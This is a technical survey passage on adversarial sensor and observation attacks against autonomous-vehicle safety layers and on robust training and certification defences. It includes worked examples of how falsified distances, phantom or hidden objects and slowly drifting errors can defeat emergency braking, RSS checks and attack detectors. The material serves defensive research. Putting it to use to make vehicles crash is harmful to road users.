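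False observations can also contradict the shield's model. Once that happens, the water-tank shield of Alshiekh and colleagues permits every action. A driving shield built the same way could stop protecting the car if its observations showed a vehicle jumping 10 m in a tenth of a second. Its designer would need to make the shield treat such a jump as a fault and keep restricting the car's actions.

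A learned safety layer has the same weakness, and its own errors may add to it. If the boundary is linear, an engineer can at least calculate the effect of a false input. For example, a boundary that matches the gap test of Nageshrao and colleagues accepts a manoeuvre if $d - 3v > 15$. At a gap of 25 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the left side is 10 and the layer rejects the manoeuvre. If the gap reads 35 m instead, the left side is 20 and the layer accepts it. Errors of up to $\Delta d$ in the gap and $\Delta v$ in the closing speed shift the left side by at most $\Delta d + 3\Delta v$.

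A small change in a neural network's input can cause a large change in its output. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) gives an example from aviation. A network estimated the position of a taxiing aircraft from runway images of 8 by 16 pixels, and a simple controller used that estimate to steer. Earlier analyses had guaranteed that, under normal conditions, the aircraft would stay on the runway from most starting positions. When the images were perturbed with ε = 0.021, the simulated aircraft left the runway.

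In a second experiment, Rober and colleagues found that changes to the sensor data within the same limit ε caused larger position errors in some places than in others. So if a safety layer receives its distances from a neural network, an engineer cannot convert ε into one fixed error in metres.

A network that estimates risk would give the adversary a second target. Suppose a designer keeps the cost critic in the car and uses it to block any action with an estimated collision cost above 0.05. Accelerating has a cost of 0.08, so the critic should block it, but a false observation that lowers the estimate by more than 0.03 lets it through. Comparing several learned models, as a fear signal might do, may not reveal the attack, because models that all start from the same false gap can all predict a safe outcome.

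### False alarms

An adversary can also understate a gap. If the true gap is 42 m but the observed gap is 32 m, the RSS check blocks a harmless acceleration. The barrier layer makes the car brake at 1.5 m/s² or more, although the car could safely accelerate at up to 3.5 m/s².

A perturbed observation can also make the car brake harder than necessary. A true gap of 35 m satisfies RSS, but if the observed gap is 25 m, the proper response requires the car to brake at 4 m/s² or more, which may surprise the driver behind. A falsely blocked lane change can make the car miss its highway exit, and a false alarm halfway through a left turn could stop it in the path of oncoming traffic.

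In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) measured false alarms in simulation. They tested a rule-based emergency brake and an adaptive cruise control that received objects detected by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They reproduced the effects of known attacks by changing the list of detected objects rather than attacking the sensor.

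A phantom obstacle on the highway triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. In nearly three quarters of these cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 s. The car hit nothing, but in 38.7% of the affected runs the headway dropped below 1.2 s immediately after the false braking, raising the risk of a rear-end collision. When Ganiuly and colleagues instead made distances appear shorter than they were, emergency braking became 46.2% more frequent, and average speed in stop-and-go traffic fell by 8.1%.

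With the RSS mask, a false alarm about the car behind can cause a crash with the car ahead. Suppose the policy's car travels at 15 m/s, 25 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, with both neighbouring lanes occupied. A third car follows 25 m behind the policy's car, also at 15 m/s. With the jerk and braking values used earlier, the mask requires a gap of 25.6 m to the car ahead, so it removes the option to accelerate. It requires only 17.8 m to the car behind, so the policy may still slow down. Braking at 2 m/s² would match the front car's speed in 2.5 s and use only 6.25 m of the gap.

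Now the adversary changes only the follower's reported distance, to 15 m. The mask removes deceleration and leaves only "hold speed". If the false reading persists, the car hits the one ahead after 5 s. Without the mask, the car could have braked, since the policy had the correct distance to the car ahead, as did the mask, and may have given braking a high probability.

### The attacked tests of the RSS mask

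He and colleagues attacked driving agents that had a runtime safety layer. Their agents, which combine the RSS mask with adversarial training, had no collisions in simulated highway traffic, even under attack. In medium traffic, the attack increased collisions by about 359% to 1,379% for three standard algorithms without a mask.

Adversarial training alone was enough to withstand most of this attack, so these results are weaker evidence for the mask than they seem. The earlier algorithm also trains against perturbed observations but has no RSS mask, and its collisions rose by only 5.7% under attack. On the merging task, its success rate under attack was only about one percentage point below that of the masked agents.

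The adversary's goal helps to explain this. He and colleagues trained it to alter the observation so that the policy's action probabilities changed as much as possible. They measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The adversary also learned to disturb how the environment responds to lower the agent's expected return. Its training included no separate goal of causing collisions and no reward for making the mask accept an unsafe manoeuvre.

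For the masked agents, the divergence under attack was close to zero. The false observations barely changed which actions the policy favored, so the mask had little more to correct than it did without the attack.

It is also unclear whether the mask received perturbed observations. He and colleagues describe the mask's input as the state of the agent, and write that the agent receives perturbed states in the attacked tests. The mask calculated its distances from false numbers if "agent" includes the mask, but still had the correct distances if only the policy network's input was perturbed. Either way, He and colleagues did not test the mask alone under attack, so the absence of collisions may be due entirely to the adversarially trained policy.

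The test on the small wheeled robot provides even less evidence about the mask, because the 8 m by 8 m space was empty and the mask had no vehicles to measure. The attack began halfway through the 150-step run. All five policies trained with D3QN, a value-based algorithm, made the robot turn, as did all five SAC policies and four of the five PPO policies. One of the five policies from the earlier adversarially trained algorithm also made it turn, while all five new policies kept it on a straight course. In one example, the new policy chose to accelerate with a probability of almost 100% both before and during the attack. The test shows that adversarial training can make a policy's choices stable on a real robot.

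To test the mask itself, researchers would need to add it to a policy with ordinary training, give the mask and the policy the same false observation, and reward the adversary for causing collisions. Repeating the test with accurate inputs to the mask would show how much it matters that the two share an observation.

The Waterloo thesis *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* introduces an attack that makes a policy overconfident in dangerous situations, and reports that its barrier layer improved safety under adversarial inputs. If the barrier function had accurate inputs, the theory predicts this result. Unless the barrier function also received the perturbed inputs, the result isn't evidence of how the layer performs when it and the policy share a false observation.

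### Experiments that falsified a safety layer's own input

The clearest measurement comes from driver assistance rather than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues tested OpenPilot, an open-source system that uses deep learning to follow the lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. In simulations where a car cruising at 50 mph approached a slower vehicle, they falsified the distance that OpenPilot's network reported. They used errors that earlier studies had found with adversarial patches (printed patterns that mislead a camera system). The error was 10 m when the true distance was below 80 m, rising to 15 m below 25 m and 38 m below 20 m.

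Without any safety intervention, all 120 attacked runs ended in an accident. OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without the attack, ten of them when the lead vehicle braked suddenly to a stop.

Chen and colleagues then added emergency braking, which depends on the time to collision. One version used the falsified distance, and the other used an independent, accurate source. They also tested attacks on OpenPilot's steering and a learned controller that took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. The learned controller always had accurate inputs.

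| Safety layer | Accidents prevented, false distance | Accidents prevented, false steering curvature | Accidents prevented, both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, same input as OpenPilot | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| Emergency braking, independent input | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Learned controller, accurate input | 32.5% | 40.00% | 23.08% |

When the distance was false, the brake that used it activated in only 19.17% of runs and prevented the same share of accidents. The brake that took its input from another source prevented all of them.

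Suppose the car is still travelling at 50 mph (22.4 m/s) and the lead vehicle, 19 m ahead, is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s). The true time to collision is 2.1 s. At this speed, the system starts braking when the time to collision falls below 5.9 s and brakes fully below 2.3 s, so it should apply full force. If the perturbation adds 38 m to the reported distance, the lead vehicle appears to be 57 m away and the time to collision appears to be 6.4 s, so the system does not brake.

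The other two attacks show that separate, accurate sensing can preserve only the safety guarantees a layer already has. Emergency braking can stop the car but cannot steer it back into its lane. With accurate input, it prevented every forward collision even when the attack falsified both distance and steering, but in 58% of those runs the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it. The learned controller did even worse with accurate input, preventing nearly all forward collisions under the distance attack but causing lane departures or side collisions in about two thirds of runs.

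Adding more safety layers did not always help. When distance and steering were both false, a simulated human driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents. Adding a check that limits acceleration commands lowered this to 38.33%, and then adding emergency braking on independent input raised it to 51.67%. Chen and colleagues attribute the overall drop to emergency braking overriding the driver, but in their figures the drop occurs before emergency braking is added.

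The experiment by Rober and colleagues with varying position errors tested a filter closer to a shield. A simulated vehicle had to stay inside a 10 m by 10 m area, and a neural network estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. The adversary changed these measurements by up to 0.05 to make the vehicle seem closer to the centre than it was. The standard filter, computed in advance by solving a game, treated the estimate as exact, and the vehicle left the area in at least one run. A filter that allowed for a bounded error kept the vehicle inside in every run. This shows that false inputs alone can make a formally derived safety layer fail, even when its model of the vehicle is correct.

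Ganiuly and colleagues also removed real vehicles from the list of detected objects. On the highway, hiding the lead vehicle for more than 0.4 s delayed emergency braking by an average of 0.6 s and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment. Overstating distances by 20% was less harmful, delaying braking by 0.5 s on average and reducing the minimum time to collision to below one second in 18.7% of runs. An error of that size would turn a gap of 32 m into 38.4 m, which is enough to change the RSS decision.

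The exact percentages may be unreliable because some of the reported figures conflict. Ganiuly and colleagues report that the time to collision never fell below 1.6 s in normal tests, but also that emergency braking, which has a threshold of 1.2 s, activated in 6.1% of them. They give a maximum deceleration of 6.0 m/s² for normal emergency braking, but later write that 4.8% of normal cases exceeded 6.5 m/s². The delay after a vehicle disappears is plausible given how the controller works, but its measured length is less certain.

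None of these three studies used a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the input errors they tested were also larger than a small change to each entry of an observation. For example, a car vanished, or a distance was wrong by 38 m, which exceeds even the 10 m in the worked example. The studies show that false inputs can defeat a runtime layer, but they do not give a collision rate for a learned driving policy when it and its RSS check, barrier function or shield receive the same slightly perturbed observation.

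## Policies and safety layers designed for perturbed inputs

A safety layer can keep its guarantee with false inputs if it checks actions against the worst traffic situation consistent with its observation. This requires a limit on how wrong the observation can be, or a sensor that the adversary cannot reach. Adversarial training instead makes the policy harder to mislead.

### Error margins for RSS and barrier functions

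Suppose again that the software divides distances by 200 m, and that it divides speeds by 15 m/s. A perturbation bound of ε = 0.05 then allows an error of 10 m in the gap and 0.75 m/s in the front car's speed. An RSS check can allow for both errors by assuming that the true gap is 10 m shorter than the reading and that the front car is 0.75 m/s slower. For the car at 15 m/s behind one at 10 m/s, the measured gap must then be at least

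$$7.5+0.25+32-\frac{9.25^2}{16}+10 \approx 44.4\ \text{m},$$

instead of 33.5 m. The false reading of 42 m now fails the check, so the layer blocks the acceleration. The RSS proof still holds, because a gap that is long enough for the worst values within the limits is also long enough for the true ones. If the adversary can also understate the car's own speed by 0.75 m/s, the required reading rises to 47.8 m.

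The margin also applies when nobody is attacking. A car with an accurate reading of 40 m is not allowed to accelerate, although 33.5 m would be enough. An adversary who understates the gap by 10 m can block acceleration at any true gap below 54.4 m. The required gap increases proportionally less on a highway. For a car at 35 m/s behind one at 30 m/s, the margin raises it by about 10%, from 123.5 to 136.3 m.

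Each metre of gap error changes the barrier layer's acceleration limit by 0.5 m/s², so a 10 m margin lowers the limit by 5 m/s². The false reading of 42 m then gives a limit of −1.5 m/s², which is correct for the true gap of 32 m. But if a reading of 32 m is accurate, the limit falls to −6.5 m/s², or −6.9 m/s² with the speed error included. The car in the RSS example brakes at only 4 m/s². Behind a car at a steady 10 m/s, the layer would settle at a measured gap of 30.75 m instead of 20 m, a time gap of about three seconds instead of two.

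With the same error limits, the shield in the lane-change example would require a reported distance of at least 26.6 m to the vehicle behind, instead of 14.6 m.

Adding a margin cannot fix a bad rule and can make it worse. In the earlier example with cars ahead and behind, the RSS mask required a 17.8 m gap to the car behind, which was 25 m away. A 10 m margin raises the required gap to 27.8 m, so the mask removes deceleration even when there is no attack and every reading is accurate. The controlled car can then only hold its speed, and it hits the car ahead.

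### Barrier functions with measurement error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derived a general margin for systems that estimate their state from measurements such as camera images. Their layer calculates $h$ and $dh/dt$ from the estimated state and permits a command $a$ only if

$$\frac{dh}{dt} - e\,\big(L_1+L_2+L_3\|a\|\big) \ge -\alpha(h).$$

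Here $e$ is the largest possible error in the estimate. The constants bound how quickly three quantities can change with the state: $L_1$ applies to the part of $dh/dt$ that does not depend on the command, $L_2$ to $\alpha(h)$, and $L_3$ to the effect of the command. A large command is risky when its effect depends on an uncertain state, so the term $L_3\|a\|$ discourages it. When $e=0$, the condition reduces to the ordinary barrier condition.

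In the car-following example, an acceleration always changes $h$ at the rate $-2a$, so $L_3$ is zero. If only the gap and the front car's speed are uncertain, $L_1$ and $L_2$ are both 1. The combined error is $\sqrt{10^2+0.75^2}\approx 10.03$, which gives a margin of about 20 and lowers the acceleration limit by 10 m/s². The direct calculation above lowered it by only 5.4 m/s². The general formula is more cautious because it uses only the total size of the error, so it must allow for a speed error of 10 m/s as well as a gap error of 10 m. Dean and colleagues also give an exact condition, which requires one command to be safe for every state compatible with the measurement. This condition is often hard to compute, but the direct calculation computes it for car following.

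Dean and colleagues' theorem assumes commands of unlimited size, but a real car may be unable to brake as hard as the condition requires. They also acknowledge that a layer with slack does not necessarily enforce the safety constraint.

They tested the layer on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, with a conventional controller. When the measured tilt was wrong by a constant 0.2, the Segway left its safe set under the ordinary barrier layer but stayed inside it under the new one. In a second test, a model trained on 800 images estimated the position and tilt from a camera, and the result was the same. The largest estimation error in the new layer's run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the layer allowed for, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run.

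The main difficulty is choosing the error limit $e$. Dean and colleagues link it to the amount of training data near each state, and note that machine learning research usually studies average errors rather than the largest error at each point. A limit derived from ordinary images does not cover images that an adversary has altered, so the designer needs a separate limit for those.

### Separate sensors and attack detection

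In the experiment on OpenPilot, emergency braking with an independent distance source prevented every accident under the distance attack, but the designer has to know which source to trust. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe CPS Under Sensor Faults and Attacks* (Clark, Li and Zhang, 2020) presents a safety layer that doesn't require this knowledge, for cyber-physical systems (CPS), meaning physical machines under software control. The paper divides the sensors into groups and assumes that an adversary can falsify any one group by any amount. For each group, the layer runs a state estimator that ignores that group's readings. It then looks for a command that satisfies the barrier condition of every estimator.

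Suppose a camera, a radar and a lidar each measure the gap, and each estimator averages two of the readings. The true gap is 32 m, but an adversary makes the camera report 42 m.

| Ignored sensor | Estimated gap | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| Radar | 37 m | 1.0 m/s² |
| Lidar | 37 m | 1.0 m/s² |

The command must satisfy all three limits, so the car brakes at no less than 1.5 m/s². The layer does not need to identify which sensor reading is false.

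If the camera reports 12 m instead, the estimates are 32, 22 and 22 m, and the strictest limit is −6.5 m/s². A car that can brake this hard will do so unnecessarily, because the layer drops a condition only when no command satisfies them all. If the car can brake at no more than 4 m/s², no command does, so the layer compares pairs of estimators that disagree. The estimator that ignores the radar gives 22 m, and the one that ignores the camera gives 32 m. The layer checks both against an estimator that uses only the lidar. The lidar reads 32 m, so the layer discards the estimate of 22 m. The same check with the radar removes the other false estimate.

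Clark and colleagues prove that the system stays safe with at least a chosen probability, provided that the remaining sensors can still determine the state when the layer ignores any two groups of sensors. They simulated a wheeled robot with a spare sensor for each of its two position coordinates, and added a constant error of 1 to one of the spares. A barrier layer that used all the sensors let the robot enter the unsafe region, but the new layer kept it out and brought it to its goal. They assumed that the robot's orientation reading was free of noise and attack.

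*Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems under Faults and Attacks* (Zhang, Li and Clark) extended the method to actuator failures. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) combined fault-tolerant estimation and control for systems that use lidar. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions for keeping a linear system safe when an attack leaves several states possible, and *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) makes the calculation faster.

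Separate sensors help only if the adversary cannot alter the data from all of them. In Fan and colleagues' driving experiments, the adversary changes the observation after any sensor data have been combined, so a safety layer that receives only this observation has no unaffected sensor data to compare it with.

An attack detector could still look for readings that contradict one another over time. If the gap reading jumps from 32 to 42 m in 0.1 s, the front car would have to be pulling away at 100 m/s. An adversary can avoid such a jump by adding the error slowly. If the reported speeds are also wrong by 0.75 m/s, the gap error can grow at that rate without contradicting them and reach 10 m after about 13 s. If the detector also tolerates a mismatch of 0.2 m per step, to avoid false alarms from sensor noise, the error can reach 10 m after 3.6 s. If the attack starts before the other vehicle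 comes into view, there may be no earlier accurate reading to compare with. A detector can therefore limit an attack, but the safety layer still needs a margin for errors that the detector misses.

### From reward-minimising adversaries to IGCARL

Adversarial training for false observations builds on the formulation that Zhang, Chen and colleagues published in 2020. An adversary $\nu$ replaces each true state $s$ with a false one from the permitted set $B(s)$, and training looks for the policy with the best return under the worst adversary:

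$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],\qquad \nu(s)\in B(s),\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s_t)).$$

One way to approximate this is to alternate between training the adversary against a fixed policy and the policy against a fixed adversary. In driving, though, such an adversary may only slow the car down.

The October 2025 method of Fan and colleagues, Intelligent General-sum Constrained Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (IGCARL), trains the policy against an adversary that seeks only collisions. At each step, the adversary chooses an acceleration that it wants the car to perform. A search of 50 small steps then looks for a perturbation within ε that brings the policy's output as close as possible to that target. The policy learns from the perturbed observations under two constraints:

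$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{i\in\{1,2\}} Q^{\text{adv}}_i(o,a)\Big]\le 0.01, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\|\pi(o)-\pi(o')\|^2\Big]\le 0.01.$$

The collision constraint, on the left, requires the policy to choose actions with a low future collision cost when the observation is accurate. Without it, Fan and colleagues argue, a policy trained under attack may treat accurate observations as false and make dangerous choices. The adversary's two value networks each estimate the collision cost, and the constraint uses the smaller estimate. This is optimistic for a cost, though it would be cautious for a reward.

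The consistency constraint, on the right, limits how much a perturbation changes the acceleration. It applies only on average, so if acceleration is measured in m/s², it could still allow an error of 7 m/s² once in 4,900 steps, or about once in 160 turns of 30 steps. It also weakens the policy's response to real changes. If readings of 32 and 42 m must lead to almost the same acceleration, the policy will react little when the gap actually shrinks from 42 to 32 m.

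Fan and colleagues compared IGCARL with an earlier adversarial training method, DARRL, from the same three researchers who built the RSS mask. By Fan and colleagues' account, DARRL's adversary also looks for collisions but plans only one step at a time, while its policy learns under a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. These are the success rates on the left turn:

| Method | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
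|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARRL | 98.50 ± 3.35% | 97.40 ± 2.48% | 57.25 ± 23.30% | 68.17 ± 2.31% |
| IGCARL | 100% | 96.00 ± 3.98% | 74.50 ± 1.32% | 87.17 ± 1.76% |

At ε = 0.05, IGCARL completed 87.17% of its turns, compared with at most 7% for the constrained and fear-model policies, but the car still crashed in the other 12.83%.

The paper claims an improvement of "at least 27.9%" over earlier methods. That figure is relative, and the absolute difference is 19 percentage points (87.17% versus 68.17%). The claim does not hold at ε = 0.01, where IGCARL scored slightly lower than DARRL.

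Both methods did better at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03, although a larger bound cannot weaken the best possible attack on a given policy. If Fan and colleagues used the same trained policies at both bounds, the adversary at ε = 0.05 must have been weaker than the best possible attack, and IGCARL's success rate under the best attack at that bound is at most about 74.5%. If they trained a separate policy for each bound, the policies trained with larger perturbations may be more robust.

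The test also favours IGCARL, because it uses the type of adversary that IGCARL trained against. Fan and colleagues tried other perturbations too, but measured changes in acceleration, not collisions. A one-step gradient attack of size 0.1 changed IGCARL's output by at most 0.1 in five sample observations. Random noise of half that size changed the output by up to 0.15 in another test, so the five observations probably missed situations in which the policy is more sensitive.

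The IGCARL paper illustrates each constraint with a single left turn but gives no success rates with either constraint removed, so the results do not show how much the constraints contribute beyond training against a strong adversary. In tests without perturbations, IGCARL averaged 12.57 m/s. This is 4.2% slower than SAC_Lag, the fastest policy, although the paper's text gives the difference as 2.5%.

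### CARRL and attacks on a few steps

In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) present criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning (CARRL), which trains a policy against an adversary that may perturb at most five of the 30 steps. At each step, the adversary chooses whether to attack and, if so, which acceleration to aim for. Its reward again depends only on collisions, so it learns to save its attacks for dangerous moments.

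When attacks are rare, the policy has little data on them to learn from. If five of 30 steps are attacked, only about 17% of the steps in a random training batch are attacked ones. CARRL therefore stores attacked and ordinary steps separately and draws half of each batch from each store.

Like IGCARL, it limits how far a perturbation may change the policy's choice, but it measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence may average at most 0.1 over the attacked steps. Averaging over all 30 steps would make the limit much weaker, because the 25 unattacked steps contribute zero and the five attacked steps could then average 0.6.

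Wei and colleagues tested the policies on the unprotected left turn in SUMO, with 500 episodes per training seed and 0.5 vehicles arriving per second. The adversary could attack up to five steps. The table compares CARRL with SAC_Lag, which had the highest success rate of the other methods at all three bounds.

| Condition | CARRL success | CARRL collisions | SAC_Lag success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 0% | 96.33% |
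| ε = 0.03 | 96.33% | 3.67% | 68.00% |
| ε = 0.05 | 95.60% | 4.40% | 48.17% |
| ε = 0.07 | 61.33% | 38.67% | 38.67% |

The paper's introduction gives the 3.67% collision rate together with a 46.1% reduction, but the two figures come from different tests. The collision rate is the result at ε = 0.03, while the reduction is a difference of 46.1 percentage points from SAC_Lag at ε = 0.05. CARRL's protection is also clearly limited, since its collision rate rises almost ninefold between ε = 0.05 and 0.07.

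SAC_Lag did much better than plain SAC under all these sparse attacks, although it had shown no advantage under the October study's continuous attack. DARRL completed 81.67% of turns in clean tests here, against 98.50% in the October study. Because results from the same group differ this much between studies, CARRL's 95.60% and IGCARL's 87.17% cannot be ranked against each other. Wei and colleagues also did not test IGCARL, whose adversary could perturb every step.

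CARRL drives more slowly than the other policies, with or without an attack. In clean tests it averaged 10.98 m/s, about 15% less than PPO, which also completed every turn. Wei and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for safety. But a slower car has more time to react, and no test shows how well an ordinary policy would withstand the attacks at 11 m/s.

They also removed the limit on the number of attacks and compared CARRL with a version trained against continuous attacks. CARRL had 26.83% fewer collisions but 6.5% fewer successes. If these figures are percentage points, as elsewhere in the paper, the share of episodes that ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn must have been about 33 points higher for CARRL. Under continuous attack, CARRL may avoid many collisions by leaving the car waiting or stuck in the intersection. In a simulation this counts only as a missed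 goal, but on a road it could cause a different accident.

### A certificate step by step

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, calculate a perturbation size ε below which no sequence of perturbations can bring the car into an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Such a certificate covers every adversary within its assumptions, not just the one used in an attack test.

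The policy uses one network to turn an image of the traffic into positions of nearby vehicles and another to assign a value to each manoeuvre. The certificate combines the two networks.

1. For a given image and ε, a verification program calculates a range that contains every vehicle position the first network could output.
2. The program then calculates the highest and lowest value that each manoeuvre could receive for positions in that range. Suppose accelerating has a value between 6 and 8, holding speed between 5 and 7, and braking between 3 and 4. The adversary might make the car accelerate or hold its speed, but it cannot make the car brake, because 4 is less than 6.
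3. A simulator performs each possible manoeuvre from the true state. Each result is a new branch, and the program repeats the calculation there until it reaches the chosen horizon.
4. If no branch contains an unsafe state, the program certifies this ε and tries a larger one. If any branch does, it returns the last value that passed.

Wu and colleagues used horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps in a highway simulator. With five manoeuvres available at each step, a full 10-step tree would have nearly 10 million end points. But most perturbations leave the policy with only one or two possible manoeuvres, and the program explored less than 0.01% of this tree.

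The certified ε is never too high as long as step 2 includes every manoeuvre the adversary could cause, but it may be too low. If step 2 included only those manoeuvres, the certified value would be within one search increment of the true limit. In practice, the ranges for large networks usually include outputs that no permitted perturbation can produce. The two-stage calculation adds to this overestimate, because the range of positions may contain combinations that no image within ε could cause. Wu and colleagues compare training methods by their certified ε but do not report how close those values come to the smallest successful attack.

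Neither ordinary training nor standard adversarial training produced a policy with a meaningful certificate. The best balance of reward and certified safety came from a method that also trained the image network to keep its range of positions close to the true positions. These policies trained with pixel perturbations of up to 1, 2 or 3 brightness levels out of 255, which cannot be compared with the ε of 0.05 for distances and speeds in the left-turn studies.

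The certificate applies to one starting situation and requires a simulator that predicts the exact outcome of each manoeuvre. In the main highway scenario, the other vehicles drove at constant speed, so the certified tree would no longer match the traffic if a real driver braked. The guarantee also ends at the horizon. A car certified for 10 steps could face an unavoidable crash on the next one because the method, unlike the layer of Krasowski and colleagues, does not check that the car can still stop.

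*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies a lower bound on the expected utility of the total reward. Training the policy to be more risk-averse raised this bound at first, but further risk aversion lowered it because the policy became too conservative. The bound does not certify collision safety, because a policy can earn more reward while becoming more dangerous, as the attacks of Liu and colleagues showed.

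### How the remedies compare

The following table sets the assumptions of each method beside its cost and its relation to runtime layers.

| Method | Assumed limit on the adversary | Cost without an attack | Runtime layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS with an error margin | Every reading has a known maximum error | Required gap of 44.4 m instead of 33.5 m in the example | Yes |
| Barrier function of Dean and colleagues | The combined error has a known maximum | More cautious commands | Yes, tested with a conventional controller |
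| Barrier functions of Clark and colleagues | Errors of any size in one group of sensors | Spare sensors and more computation | Yes, tested with a conventional controller |
| IGCARL | Up to ε at every step | 4.2% slower than SAC_Lag | None |
| CARRL | Up to ε, at no more than five steps in training | 15% slower than PPO | None |
| Certificate of Wu and colleagues | Up to ε at every step | Depends on the training method | None |

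The layers and the certificate work against any adversary within the stated limit, whereas IGCARL and CARRL have no such guarantee because they were trained against particular adversaries. However, IGCARL and CARRL need no model of the road while driving, and they have results in traffic, which the two barrier methods for false measurements lack.

Combining an adversarially trained policy with a layer that has an error margin seems sensible, because the policy would propose fewer dangerous commands and the layer would block those that remain. He et al. combined adversarial training with a runtime layer, but their RSS mask had no margin for perturbed observations, and their tests did not measure the mask's effect separately. Outside driving, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) adds a runtime filter to learned policies that keep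 small drones apart when satellite positioning is degraded. It presents the filter as a complement to robust training or a substitute for it.

On the unprotected left turn, the margin would apply to the gap in oncoming traffic. Suppose the car needs 4 s to clear the intersection and the oncoming car travels at 15 m/s. With accurate readings, a simple check would require a gap of at least 60 m. With a distance error of up to 10 m and a speed error of up to 0.75 m/s, the check would require $15.75\times4+10=73$ m. If oncoming cars keep arriving 65 m apart, a car using the margin never turns, even when there is no attack.
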